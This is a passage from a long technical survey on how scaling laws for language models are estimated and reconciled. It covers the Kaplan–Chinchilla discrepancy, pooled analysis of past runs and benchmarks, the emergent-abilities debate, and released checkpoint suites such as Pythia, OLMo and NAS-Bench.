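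Exponents fitted to so few models can change substantially with the choice of models. *Gemstones* (McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2025) refitted the recovered Chinchilla data with only five of the models, and the exponent rose from 0.51 to 0.61. It is therefore partly luck that 0.49 and 0.74 match 0.50 and 0.73 so closely. The difference between 0.49 and 0.74 is better evidence, because both values come from the same five models and only the counting changed.

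Pearce and Song also compared learning-rate schedules on these models. The exponent was 0.46 with one decay per model, as in the Kaplan study, and 0.49 with several training lengths per model and a decay matched to each, as in the Chinchilla study. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation, the second exponent should be lower than the first.

### Correcting one factor at a time

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the Kaplan result with new models, then removed the suspected faults one at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two web text datasets, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. They used a version of the IsoFLOP method to estimate the best model size at each of 12 compute budgets.

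Their starting point was higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted that exponent for batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each change to its weights. Most of the original runs used batches of about 524,000 tokens, which are too large for small models, so Kaplan and colleagues estimated how much compute each run would have needed with smaller batches. Before this adjustment, the exponent was 0.88.

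| Stage | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan setup reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output layer counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

A model's output layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. In many models it shares its weights with the embedding table, which may be why Kaplan and colleagues left both out when they counted a model's size. Looking up an embedding takes almost no compute, but the output layer takes a lot. Leaving it out makes Porian and colleagues' largest model appear 8% smaller than it is and their smallest 94% smaller.

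The 3,000 warmup steps covered 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens, so its training would end long before the warmup did. Small models therefore had to train on far more data than was otherwise useful to finish warmup. Porian and colleagues set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

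**Optimizer settings.** With the original batch size, the 5-million-parameter model would get only about 200 weight updates. Porian and colleagues ran a sweep of 642 short runs to find better settings for small models, then extrapolated the trends to larger ones. The best batch size for the smallest model was about a thirtieth of that for the largest. Unexpectedly, small batches worked poorly until they raised β₂, which controls how heavily the optimizer smooths its record of recent gradients.

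With all these corrections, the predicted model size at Chinchilla's compute budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. As a further check, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the long warmup and the old way of counting. The exponent went back up to 0.717, close to Kaplan and colleagues' adjusted 0.73.

Every run in the tuning sweep lasted for 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla ratio, so the chosen settings might favor that ratio. Porian and colleagues tested this without new training. They took losses from earlier points in the same runs and estimated how much better each model would have done with settings tuned for shorter training. The exponent changed by less than 0.032 and moved further from the Kaplan value.

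Together, the experiments took 3.03 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.5% of the compute used for Chinchilla. They used 22,300 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $45,000 at $2 an hour.

### Learning-rate decay was not the cause

The stages in the table also test Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent from 0.602 to 0.571 on RefinedWeb, which left most of the gap. The last stage reached 0.497 without any decay, so decay isn't necessary to get the Chinchilla exponent.

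Hoffmann and colleagues were right that learning rate decay improves a model, and Porian and colleagues found that the benefit grows with compute. But decay lowers the loss without changing the best model size very much. The original explanation would be more accurate if "schedule" included the warmup, which did matter. Porian and colleagues consider this reading but reject it because the figure Hoffmann and colleagues offered as evidence varied only the decay.

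### Where the two accounts differ

Pearce and Song, like Porian and colleagues, attribute the discrepancy at least partly to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Both groups also find that learning-rate decay matters little, while a well-chosen learning rate matters a lot. They disagree about how much the counting explains. Pearce and Song consider it the main cause and the other differences minor. In Porian and colleagues' RefinedWeb results, the exponent falls by 0.338 in total, of which the output layer accounts for 0.129, warmup for 0.104 and optimizer tuning for 0.105. McLeish and colleagues overstate Porian and colleagues' result when they write that both groups attribute most of the discrepancy to the excluded embeddings.

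Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues partly because they set out to explain a different number. Their target, an exponent of 0.73, already includes a correction for batch size, so they had less need for optimizer tuning as an explanation. Their calculation can't show whether warmup mattered, because the Chinchilla formula has no term for it and the difference in parameter counting alone already gives an exponent slightly above 0.73. Porian and colleagues changed the warmup while holding the other settings constant, which is much stronger evidence that it contributed.

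The size of the counting effect also depends on the models. Schaeffer and colleagues compared how much the exponent α rises in the two studies when the missing parameters are included. It rose by 0.080 in Porian and colleagues' study and by 0.231 in Pearce and Song's. The second increase is nearly three times the first, although Schaeffer and colleagues call the results quantitatively similar. Pearce and Song trained far smaller models, for which their own derivation implies a larger effect.

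### When to stop refitting and pay for a run

The effect of the counting error could be calculated from the dimensions of the models and a formula for the loss, but the effects of warmup and optimizer settings could not. Kaplan and colleagues' raw data are not public, and even full access to them would not have settled the matter. Nearly all the runs used the same warmup, so the data could not show the effect of changing it.

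A careful reader could still have suspected both causes. One of Kaplan and colleagues' plots shows that, for many budgets, the best number of training steps was close to or below the 3,000 warmup steps. They also list as a caveat that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs. A reader could have thought of an experiment from these clues, but could not have told whether warmup changed the exponent by 0.01 or by 0.1. There was no such clue to the β₂ problem, which Porian and colleagues found only because some of their new runs went badly.

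A practical rule is to list the possible causes of a discrepancy and check which ones vary in the existing data. Reanalysis can estimate the effects of those causes, and sometimes of others whose effects follow from a formula. Once the only possible causes left are settings that every run shared, more refitting is unlikely to help, and a small run that changes one of those settings is more useful. The calculation still helps because it makes a definite prediction that the run can test, as Pearce and Song's five models did.

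Such runs can take little compute if they are well chosen. One of Porian and colleagues' scaling experiments with a constant learning rate took 1.54 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1,100 GPU-hours at the average speed of their runs. Their sweep took 2.04 × 10^20 FLOP, but they concluded afterward that using only models of up to 57 million parameters would have given similar settings with a fourteenth of the compute.

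Small runs were enough here because the faults were worst at small scale. In a large model, the output layer is a tiny share of the compute, a fixed warmup is short compared with the run, and the optimizer settings matter less. Disagreements about large models are harder to resolve with small runs. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that keeps Chinchilla's terms but raises their sum to an extra fitted power, following Kaplan and colleagues. The formula's best ratio of tokens to parameters moves away from Chinchilla's as compute grows, and the two differ 100-fold at the scale of the largest current models. To decide between the formulas, researchers will probably need runs well beyond the size at which the predictions are still close.

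New runs also require new choices about analysis. McLeish and colleagues trained 22 models and saved over 4,000 checkpoints. When they fitted the best points on the training curves, the exponent was 0.46 with all the checkpoints and 0.80 with only those after 120 billion tokens. Other researchers can check such choices more easily when the data and code are public. Porian and colleagues released their data, code and checkpoints, and *Practical Scaling Laws* has since used 238 data points from their runs in place of the Kaplan data, which nobody outside OpenAI can refit.

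## Learning from the logs, checkpoints and scores of past runs

The disputes over the Chinchilla and Kaplan scaling laws each concerned the training runs of one laboratory. Many other laboratories publish loss curves, checkpoints and benchmark scores, and since 2024 several groups have pooled these records to forecast what large models can do, measure how accurate scaling laws usually are, and estimate how fast training methods improve.

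### How to analyze past runs

Researchers first choose a question that the records could answer, such as what a model ten times larger would score on a given benchmark. They then note which settings varied, because records can't show the effect of a setting that was the same in every run, such as the warmup in Kaplan and colleagues' runs. They treat two settings that always changed together as one.

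Next, researchers collect the records, including those of failed runs, and convert them to common units. Losses are comparable only if they were measured on the same test text, and scores are comparable only if the models were given the same prompts.

Before fitting a formula, researchers hold some runs back. If they want to forecast larger models, they should hold back the largest runs, because a random selection only tests whether the formula works within the range of sizes it was fitted to. They fit the formula to the remaining runs, predict the held-back ones and report the error. If they then adjust the formula to reduce that error, the held-back runs no longer provide a fair test. The strictest test is to publish predictions for runs whose results nobody has seen yet.

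### Predicting hard tasks from standard benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) followed nearly all of these steps in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used the scores of 77 public models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. Training compute is a poor guide to capability across families, because some developers train far more capable models than others with the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore described each model by its scores on standard benchmarks.

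They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation among models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three captured about 97%. These three numbers, S₁ to S₃, then predict accuracy on a harder task:

accuracy = σ(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

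The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the fit determines the weights w and the constant c. Within a family, the three numbers rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and tested it on the 30 larger ones. On four tasks where other researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability, the formula predicted fairly well where accuracy would start to rise sharply, even when the models used to fit it did little better than chance. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. The team published its fitted formulas in May 2024. In September it checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the predictions remained accurate.

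The forecasts for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, rest on less evidence. The formula accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker models, but it was tested on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one benchmark and only GPT-4 for the other. The method also needs a model's scores on the standard benchmarks. To forecast a model's performance before training it, a developer would first have to predict those scores from compute, which works only within a model family.

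Pooling scores takes no training, but a new task still requires running many models on it. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

### What checkpoints add to a scaling law

For *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2025), Choshen, Zhang and Andreas collected losses from 1.9 million training steps of 485 models. Some developers had published their data, others sent it privately, and the team read some of it from figures. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, each time leaving out the largest models of a family and predicting their loss from the smaller ones.

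Predictions improved substantially when the fit included losses from partway through training as well as the final ones, although including roughly the first 10% of each run made the fit worse. This is compatible with Hoffmann and colleagues' warning that losses are too high before the learning rate has decayed, because forecasting the loss and estimating an exponent are different goals. Extra points reduce noise in the forecast, but a small, consistent error in those points can still distort the exponent, as the large swings in McLeish and colleagues' exponents suggest.

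The lowest error that Choshen and colleagues typically saw was about 4% of the loss. Some of this error is due to chance, because training the same model with a different random seed, which sets its starting weights and the order of its data, can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Several small models are therefore sometimes more useful than one large one. An error of 4% is small enough to compare many training choices, since those that researchers consider worth adopting usually change the loss by 4% to 50%. But the original and corrected Chinchilla laws recommend splits whose losses differ by only 0.2%, so predictions with a 4% error can't show which split is better.

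Choshen and colleagues also tried borrowing the size terms, A and α, from another family's law, so that a new family needs only one run. With checkpoints from 1-billion-parameter OLMo models, they predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to within 1%. But borrowing terms is risky when the target model is much larger than the one used to predict it. For OPT, the same approach missed the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model by 37% when they started from 8.7 billion parameters, and by 15% from 30 billion.

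### Carrying a scaling law to a new dataset

A developer who changes the training data would normally have to fit a new law. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, looked for a way to translate the old one. They trained 88 models on each of six datasets, some of ordinary web text and one entirely of code, and paired models that had the same size and number of training tokens. The losses L₀ and L₁ on two datasets followed a simple relation:

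L₁ = K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

E₀ and E₁ are the E terms of the two datasets' scaling laws. K and κ are fitted, and κ was between 0.88 and 1.13 for every pair of datasets. The relation still held for models trained with 20 times the compute of the largest models used in the fit.

Translating an old law to the new dataset, using as few as eight runs there, gave much better predictions than fitting a law to those eight runs alone. The relation also implies that the best model size for a given budget is the same on both datasets, because L₁ always rises with L₀ and so both are lowest at the same size. Brandfonbrener and colleagues caution that this may fail for other pairs of datasets.

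Their study itself needed a lot of compute. It used 528 models plus six larger test models, and the test models alone took 6 × 10^21 FLOP, twice as much as all of Porian and colleagues' experiments. Later users can save compute by starting from the published models.

### Separating better algorithms from more compute

New models beat old ones partly because developers use more compute and partly because they use better algorithms and data. Existing scores might show how much each contributes, but few benchmarks stay useful for long, because a test that is hard for one generation of models is often too easy for the next.

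Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and fitted

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

with one capability for each model, and one difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The fit takes seconds. Because adding 1 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, the team set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. That choice affects only the units.

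On this scale the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To divide the gain, Ho and colleagues assumed

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of compute and b the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their central values were 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, which gives a factor of about 6 a year.

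The weak point is the estimate of k, the effect of compute. Compute and algorithms have improved together, so across all models a large k with slow algorithmic progress fits the data about as well as a small k with fast progress. To avoid this confounding, Ho and colleagues estimated k within model families, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute varies, but they found enough data for only three families.

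| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

The estimate changes greatly with the choice of runs even though every version fits the scores, which is the usual sign of confounding. The sixfold estimate depends on a dozen models from one developer. Scores for another model family with a fixed recipe would narrow it, but more scores for other models would not help much.

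Ho and colleagues also tested whether their scale could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress, using artificial scores for which they knew whether one had occurred. The method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the cases where there was none. On the real scores, it found that progress had nearly doubled in speed from April 2024. With so many false alarms, that result needs support from other data, such as a separate study of how long a task AI models can complete, which had found a similar change in 2024.

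### When every run used the same ratio

Past runs can also lack variation in the quantity being studied. After the Chinchilla paper, many developers trained every model in a series on about 20 tokens per parameter. Because that ratio barely varies, even the logs of 1,000 such runs would be weak evidence of how much a model would gain from more data.

With D = 20N, the Chinchilla formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β has only one variable left, the model size N. Take α and β both as 0.35. Since 20^0.35 is 2.853, the formula becomes

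L = E + (A + B/2.853)/N^0.35

The logs can determine the sum A + B/2.853, but not A and B separately. If the sum is 1,000, the two laws below fit all 1,000 runs equally well.

| | Law in which size matters most | Law in which data matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 200 |
| B | 571 | 2,283 |
| Loss above E, 100 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Loss above E, 100 million parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.41 | 0.88 |
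| Best number of tokens per parameter | 0.4 | 1,050 |

The two laws agree only at 20 tokens per parameter. One implies that developers should use almost no data per parameter, and the other implies that they should use 50 times as much as they do now. The same problem arises when the exponents are unequal, because swapping the size and data terms and adjusting the constants for the factor of 20 gives exactly the same fit at that ratio.

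A and B are not statistically identifiable from these runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves a similar result for four formulas, including those of Kaplan and Chinchilla. When all the runs have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a near-continuous range of coefficients fits them almost equally well but gives different predictions at other ratios. The residuals are small, and predictions are accurate for held-back runs with the same ratio, so neither check reveals the problem. A bootstrap does, because A and B vary widely from sample to sample while their combined effect stays fixed.

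Training the 100-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens would decide between the two laws, which the 1,000 logs could not do. The laws' predictions for that run differ by 0.53, far more than chance would produce. The run would take 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 13 hours on one H800 at 25% utilization.

### Missing failures and leaked test questions

Records often omit the runs that went wrong. Suppose a laboratory tries a high learning rate in 20 runs, and someone deletes the eight that diverge, meaning that their loss shoots up. The other 12 reach an average loss of 2.90, against 2.95 for 20 runs at a lower rate. The high rate then looks better in the log, although two in five of its runs failed. Uneven numbers of runs per setting or gaps in the run numbers can reveal the deletions. An analyst can keep failures in the results by reporting the share of all runs that reached a given loss,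 since a failed run counts as one that did not reach it.

Public models are also a selected sample, because developers tend to release the ones that turned out well, so a law fitted to them describes models good enough to publish. Other gaps are accidental. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, could study the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model only from 84 billion tokens onward, because its creators had lost the earlier checkpoints. Some records also don't show that the code changed. Choshen and colleagues report that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has two versions, from before and after its developers fixed inconsistencies in their code, and that the losses differ by 40%. An analyst who mixed them up would wrongly attribute a large effect to some other setting.

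If benchmark questions leak into the training data, which is called contamination, a model can score well by remembering the answers. A contaminated model or model family does better on certain old benchmarks than its other results predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suspected contamination in one family, INCITE, because it departed slightly from the pattern of the others.

Unusually good scores can also have causes other than contamination. In Ho and colleagues' data, several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, which probably reflects what Anthropic chose to train for. Ruan and colleagues found that the Phi models scored unusually well for their compute, and attributed this to synthetic training data. The records leave out the compute used to produce that data. To tell contamination from skill, researchers can test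 the models on newly written questions of the same kind. Neither group's formula has a term for contamination, so leaked answers count as capability in both.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called such abilities emergent. If abilities do appear without warning, researchers can't use small models to predict what a large one will be able to do, including anything dangerous. The dispute that followed shows how much researchers can learn by rescoring existing outputs.

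*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.3, a model gets about one question in 400 right, so it will usually score zero on a 100-question test.

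"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how outputs are scored. On multiplication and addition problems, accuracy rose sharply with model size across four sizes of GPT-3, but scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens showed a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The paper also reanalyzed public outputs from LaMDA, a Google model family. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

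They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on how many tasks use those metrics. The rescored outputs are more convincing because only the metric changed.

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), replied that the exact answer is often what matters. For example, an answer of 37 is no use to someone who asks for 15 + 23. He also pointed to tasks where scores still jump under partial credit, such as writing words in a phonetic alphabet, and noted that nobody had used smooth metrics to predict when exact answers would improve. A year later, Ruan and colleagues partly achieved such predictions, though they used a model's other scores as the input.

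A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), objects to the score that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used to identify emergence. The score divides the range of results by the median step from one model size to the next. If four models get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, the range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the score is 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, even though the last step is a jump of 70 points.

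Checkpoints provided stronger evidence against the view that the choice of metric fully explains emergent abilities. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and evaluated checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability of the correct answer, a continuous metric, showed the same threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this score can improve without any progress on the task.

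In their 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict partly because it depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. For each question, they measured how well the score correlated with training compute across a model family. The correlation was above 0.75 on about 90% of the questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer, but on only 40% when that probability was taken relative to the other options. For example, if the probability of the right option rises from 0.1% to 1% while that of a wrong one rises from 0.05% to 2%, the model has learned something but now gets the question wrong. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability, because it also depends on the wrong options. Smooth metrics therefore help less with forecasting than the 2023 paper suggested.

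Recent work suggests that the jumps are real within a single run but differ from run to run. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on addition from different seeds split into two groups, one much better than the other, even under a continuous metric. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues studied this variation in the published Pythia checkpoints for *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026). They used five small model sizes, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. They searched each run for the checkpoint where the model could first complete a repeated sequence of numbers. Halving the search range each time reduced the evaluations per run from 154 to about eight.

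The probability of the right answer stayed near zero and then jumped between neighboring checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied with the seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models. Baherwani and colleagues then copied the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses, from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before. This recovered most of the ability, so the new patterns probably caused it. Most of these tests used single prompts and models of at most 410 million parameters.

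Both sides can be partly right, because an average over many questions or seeds may rise smoothly even when each run learns each skill abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that metrics explain some reported jumps but not all, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are. Researchers could show that the choice of metric matters by rescoring outputs, but to explain the remaining jumps they needed checkpoints and runs repeated with different seeds, which exist only where someone paid for the runs and saved them.

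### AI agents as analysts of past runs

*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can find scaling laws in public records. It has 30 tasks built from 14 sources, covering language models, image models and protein models. Two of those sources alone used 1.09 × 10^23 FLOP of training, or about 120,000 GPU-hours at 25% utilization. An agent receives the results of smaller runs, chooses its own formula and predicts the results of larger runs that it can't see. The benchmark scores these predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the hidden results, and negative for worse ones.

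With all the smaller runs available, the eight agent systems reached median R² values of 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.46 for a standard power law. The comparison favors the agents because Meng and colleagues kept only tasks on which the standard law did badly. Even so, about one attempt in nine produced either no usable prediction or one no better than the average.

In another version of the test, the agents saw only a price list of past runs and had to choose which results to buy. Each purchase revealed a recorded result, so no training took place. The median R² fell to between 0.24 and 0.57. Agents that bought every result did as well as before, so the drop came from the choice of which results to buy. The agents preferred cheap runs, which often left out the variation they needed. One agent bought 51 results but none for two combinations of batch size and learning rate that appeared among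 the hidden runs, and its R² was −83. Another studied the curve's shape in four cheap groups of models and assumed the same exponent for 14 other groups, where it had bought only two small runs each. Those 14 groups produced 96% of its error.

Human analysts face the same faults, and the agents did not reliably notice them. The results also give some evidence about how much more labor can add. With the full records, the eight systems finished within 0.03 of each other, so replacing one with another made almost no difference. When they had to choose the runs, the gap between the best and the worst was about ten times as large. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, typically used only 4% of the budget that all the runs would have required.

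## Using released model suites and shared baselines

The agents in *SLDBench v2* could obtain only results already recorded, and the records from most past runs suited only one project. Some laboratories train models mainly for other people to study. If they release enough about each run, later researchers can use the run to study questions the original team never considered.

### What a suite has to include

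The best-known early case is *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), a suite from the research group EleutherAI with eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens, and all the sizes saw the same text in the same order. The team saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps. The OPT family had models with only two public checkpoints, and BLOOM had models with eight.

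Checkpoints show when a model acquires a skill, and the data order shows what text it had been trained on by then. Biderman and colleagues used both to test whether models memorize text from late in training better than text from early in training. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 32. Memorized sequences were spread evenly over training, so a text's position made little difference. The test covers 64 of every 2,048 tokens and updates no weights, so it takes about 1% of the compute of the original run.

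With the training code and the optimizer's saved state, researchers can also resume a run after changing one thing. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on one of their tests. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, repeating that portion takes about 2,300 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 33,500 for the whole run.

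One set of eight models takes 136,070 A100-hours to train. The team trained both sets twice, because in the first round three sizes used larger batches than the others and the two largest followed a different learning-rate decay. Anyone comparing sizes in the first version could have mistaken the effects of these settings for effects of size. Four sets at that rate come to 544,280 A100-hours, and the true total was probably higher because the first round lacked a software improvement that sped up the second. Storage needs are small by comparison, at about 15 terabytes for all the checkpoints at two bytes per parameter.

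### Seeds, shapes and newer models

Pythia has one run per size and dataset, so researchers can't use it to tell how much of a result is due to chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for 45 new runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. Final accuracy varied little between seeds, except in two of the 410-million-parameter runs, the only runs with sudden spikes in their loss. The team released these two runs with the rest, so others can study them for early signs of instability.

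McLeish and colleagues trained 22 model designs, ranging from shallow and wide to deep and narrow, on more than 10 trillion tokens in total. The deep models reached a lower loss for the same number of FLOP but took much longer to train with common open-source software. In most other model families, depth and width increase together, so their records could not have shown this.

The nonprofit institute Ai2 publishes the OLMo models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which Ai2 released with the data, code, logs and checkpoints from every stage of training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 of these checkpoints, from three stages, to study how models learn language.

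On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a smaller suite that *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents as a resource for research with modest compute. According to PyTorchKR's summary, *Olmicro* (2026), it includes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, 1,707 checkpoints, logs and optimizer states. The summary says Pythia needed a successor because even its largest model scores at chance on MMLU and below 5% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, so Pythia is of little use for studying how such abilities develop. Olmicro leaves out the models from Ai2's later fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning experiments, but the technical report gives their scores.

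### How much compute later studies save

Baherwani and colleagues used the PolyPythias runs and the original Pythia runs of the same sizes to study sudden jumps in ability. At Pythia's training speeds, repeating the runs of the three larger sizes would take 40,800 A100-hours, and repeating those of the two smallest would add at most about 10,000.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B to compare the model's internal activity with human brain activity. It found that a difference between the left and right halves of the brain in how well the model predicts their activity emerges along with the model's formal command of language. The checkpoints span about 4 trillion tokens of training, or 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Repeating that run would take about 190,000 GPU-hours on H800s at 25% utilization, or $380,000 at $2 an hour.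 The study also checked its result on two Pythia models, which took 47,740 A100-hours to train.

These figures estimate what it would take to repeat the training runs. The true savings are probably smaller, because without the checkpoints most university groups would have used a much smaller model or dropped the question rather than pay for such runs. Still, if 100 studies use Pythia, each one's share of the original compute is about 5,400 A100-hours, less than it takes to train the 1.4-billion-parameter model once.

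### Choosing training data with small models

Developers often choose training data by training small models on several datasets and picking the dataset that gives the best results. Testing how often this identifies the best dataset for a larger model requires training large models on the rejected datasets too. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) did this for *DataDecide*, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. They trained 1,050 models and saved more than 30,000 checkpoints. For most model sizes, the runs with the second and third seeds stopped a quarter of the way through training.

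The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues compared the average benchmark accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models trained on the two datasets, then checked whether smaller models ranked the datasets the same way. The ranking from 150-million-parameter models matched for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

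For the same compute, eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes did no better than this simple ranking at one size. That is somewhat surprising, because a fitted curve, unlike the ranking, can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow.

The benchmark and the metric mattered more. ARC Easy, a set of science questions, gave useful rankings with very little compute, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were better than guessing only when they came from partly trained models of the target size. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models by the probability of the correct answer, they could predict over 80% of the winners on several benchmarks with 0.01% of the target compute, about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters. Near the target size, accuracy and other metrics that take the wrong options into account worked better.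 This fits Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends on the wrong options too.

The experiments took about 820,000 hours on H100 GPUs, which would cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour. That looks high for the FLOP involved, because at 25% utilization it would be enough to train all 1,050 models at the largest size, and most are far smaller. Small models use GPUs inefficiently, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers can now test a new benchmark or a new way of ranking datasets on the released models. They can't use the suite to compare different amounts of data per parameter, because all the models use the same ratio.

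### Lookup tables of finished experiments

If a set of possible experiments is small enough, researchers can run all of them and publish the results as a table. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) did this in *NAS-Bench-101* for neural architecture search, in which an algorithm looks for a good network design. They limited the building blocks so that only about 423,000 distinct designs were possible. They then trained each one to classify small images, three times at each of four training lengths. This produced over 5 million trained networks and took more than 100 years of computing on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

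A search algorithm can then look up a design's results instead of training it. Each lookup returns the accuracy from one of the three repeats, picked at random to imitate the noise of real training, and adds the recorded training time to a running total. The search ends when the total reaches a limit. Its score is the gap in test accuracy between the design it chose and the best one in the table. An average entry took about ten TPU-minutes to produce, so running a 1,000-design search 100 times would take about 17,000 TPU-hours without the table.

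Ying and colleagues trained each network from scratch for each training length, though they could have saved compute by training it once and recording its accuracy along the way. They used separate runs to avoid the mismatch between learning-rate schedule and training length that Hoffmann and colleagues objected to in Kaplan's study.

*NAS-Bench-201* (2020) extended the idea behind NAS-Bench-101. It covers 15,625 designs on several image datasets and compares ten search algorithms. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021), NAS-Bench-1Shot1 reused 120 TPU-years of computation from NAS-Bench-101 to build three new test problems. Users train one large network that contains all the designs, then look up how each design performs. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper on optimization methods, still used NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 as test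 problems six years after the first one appeared.

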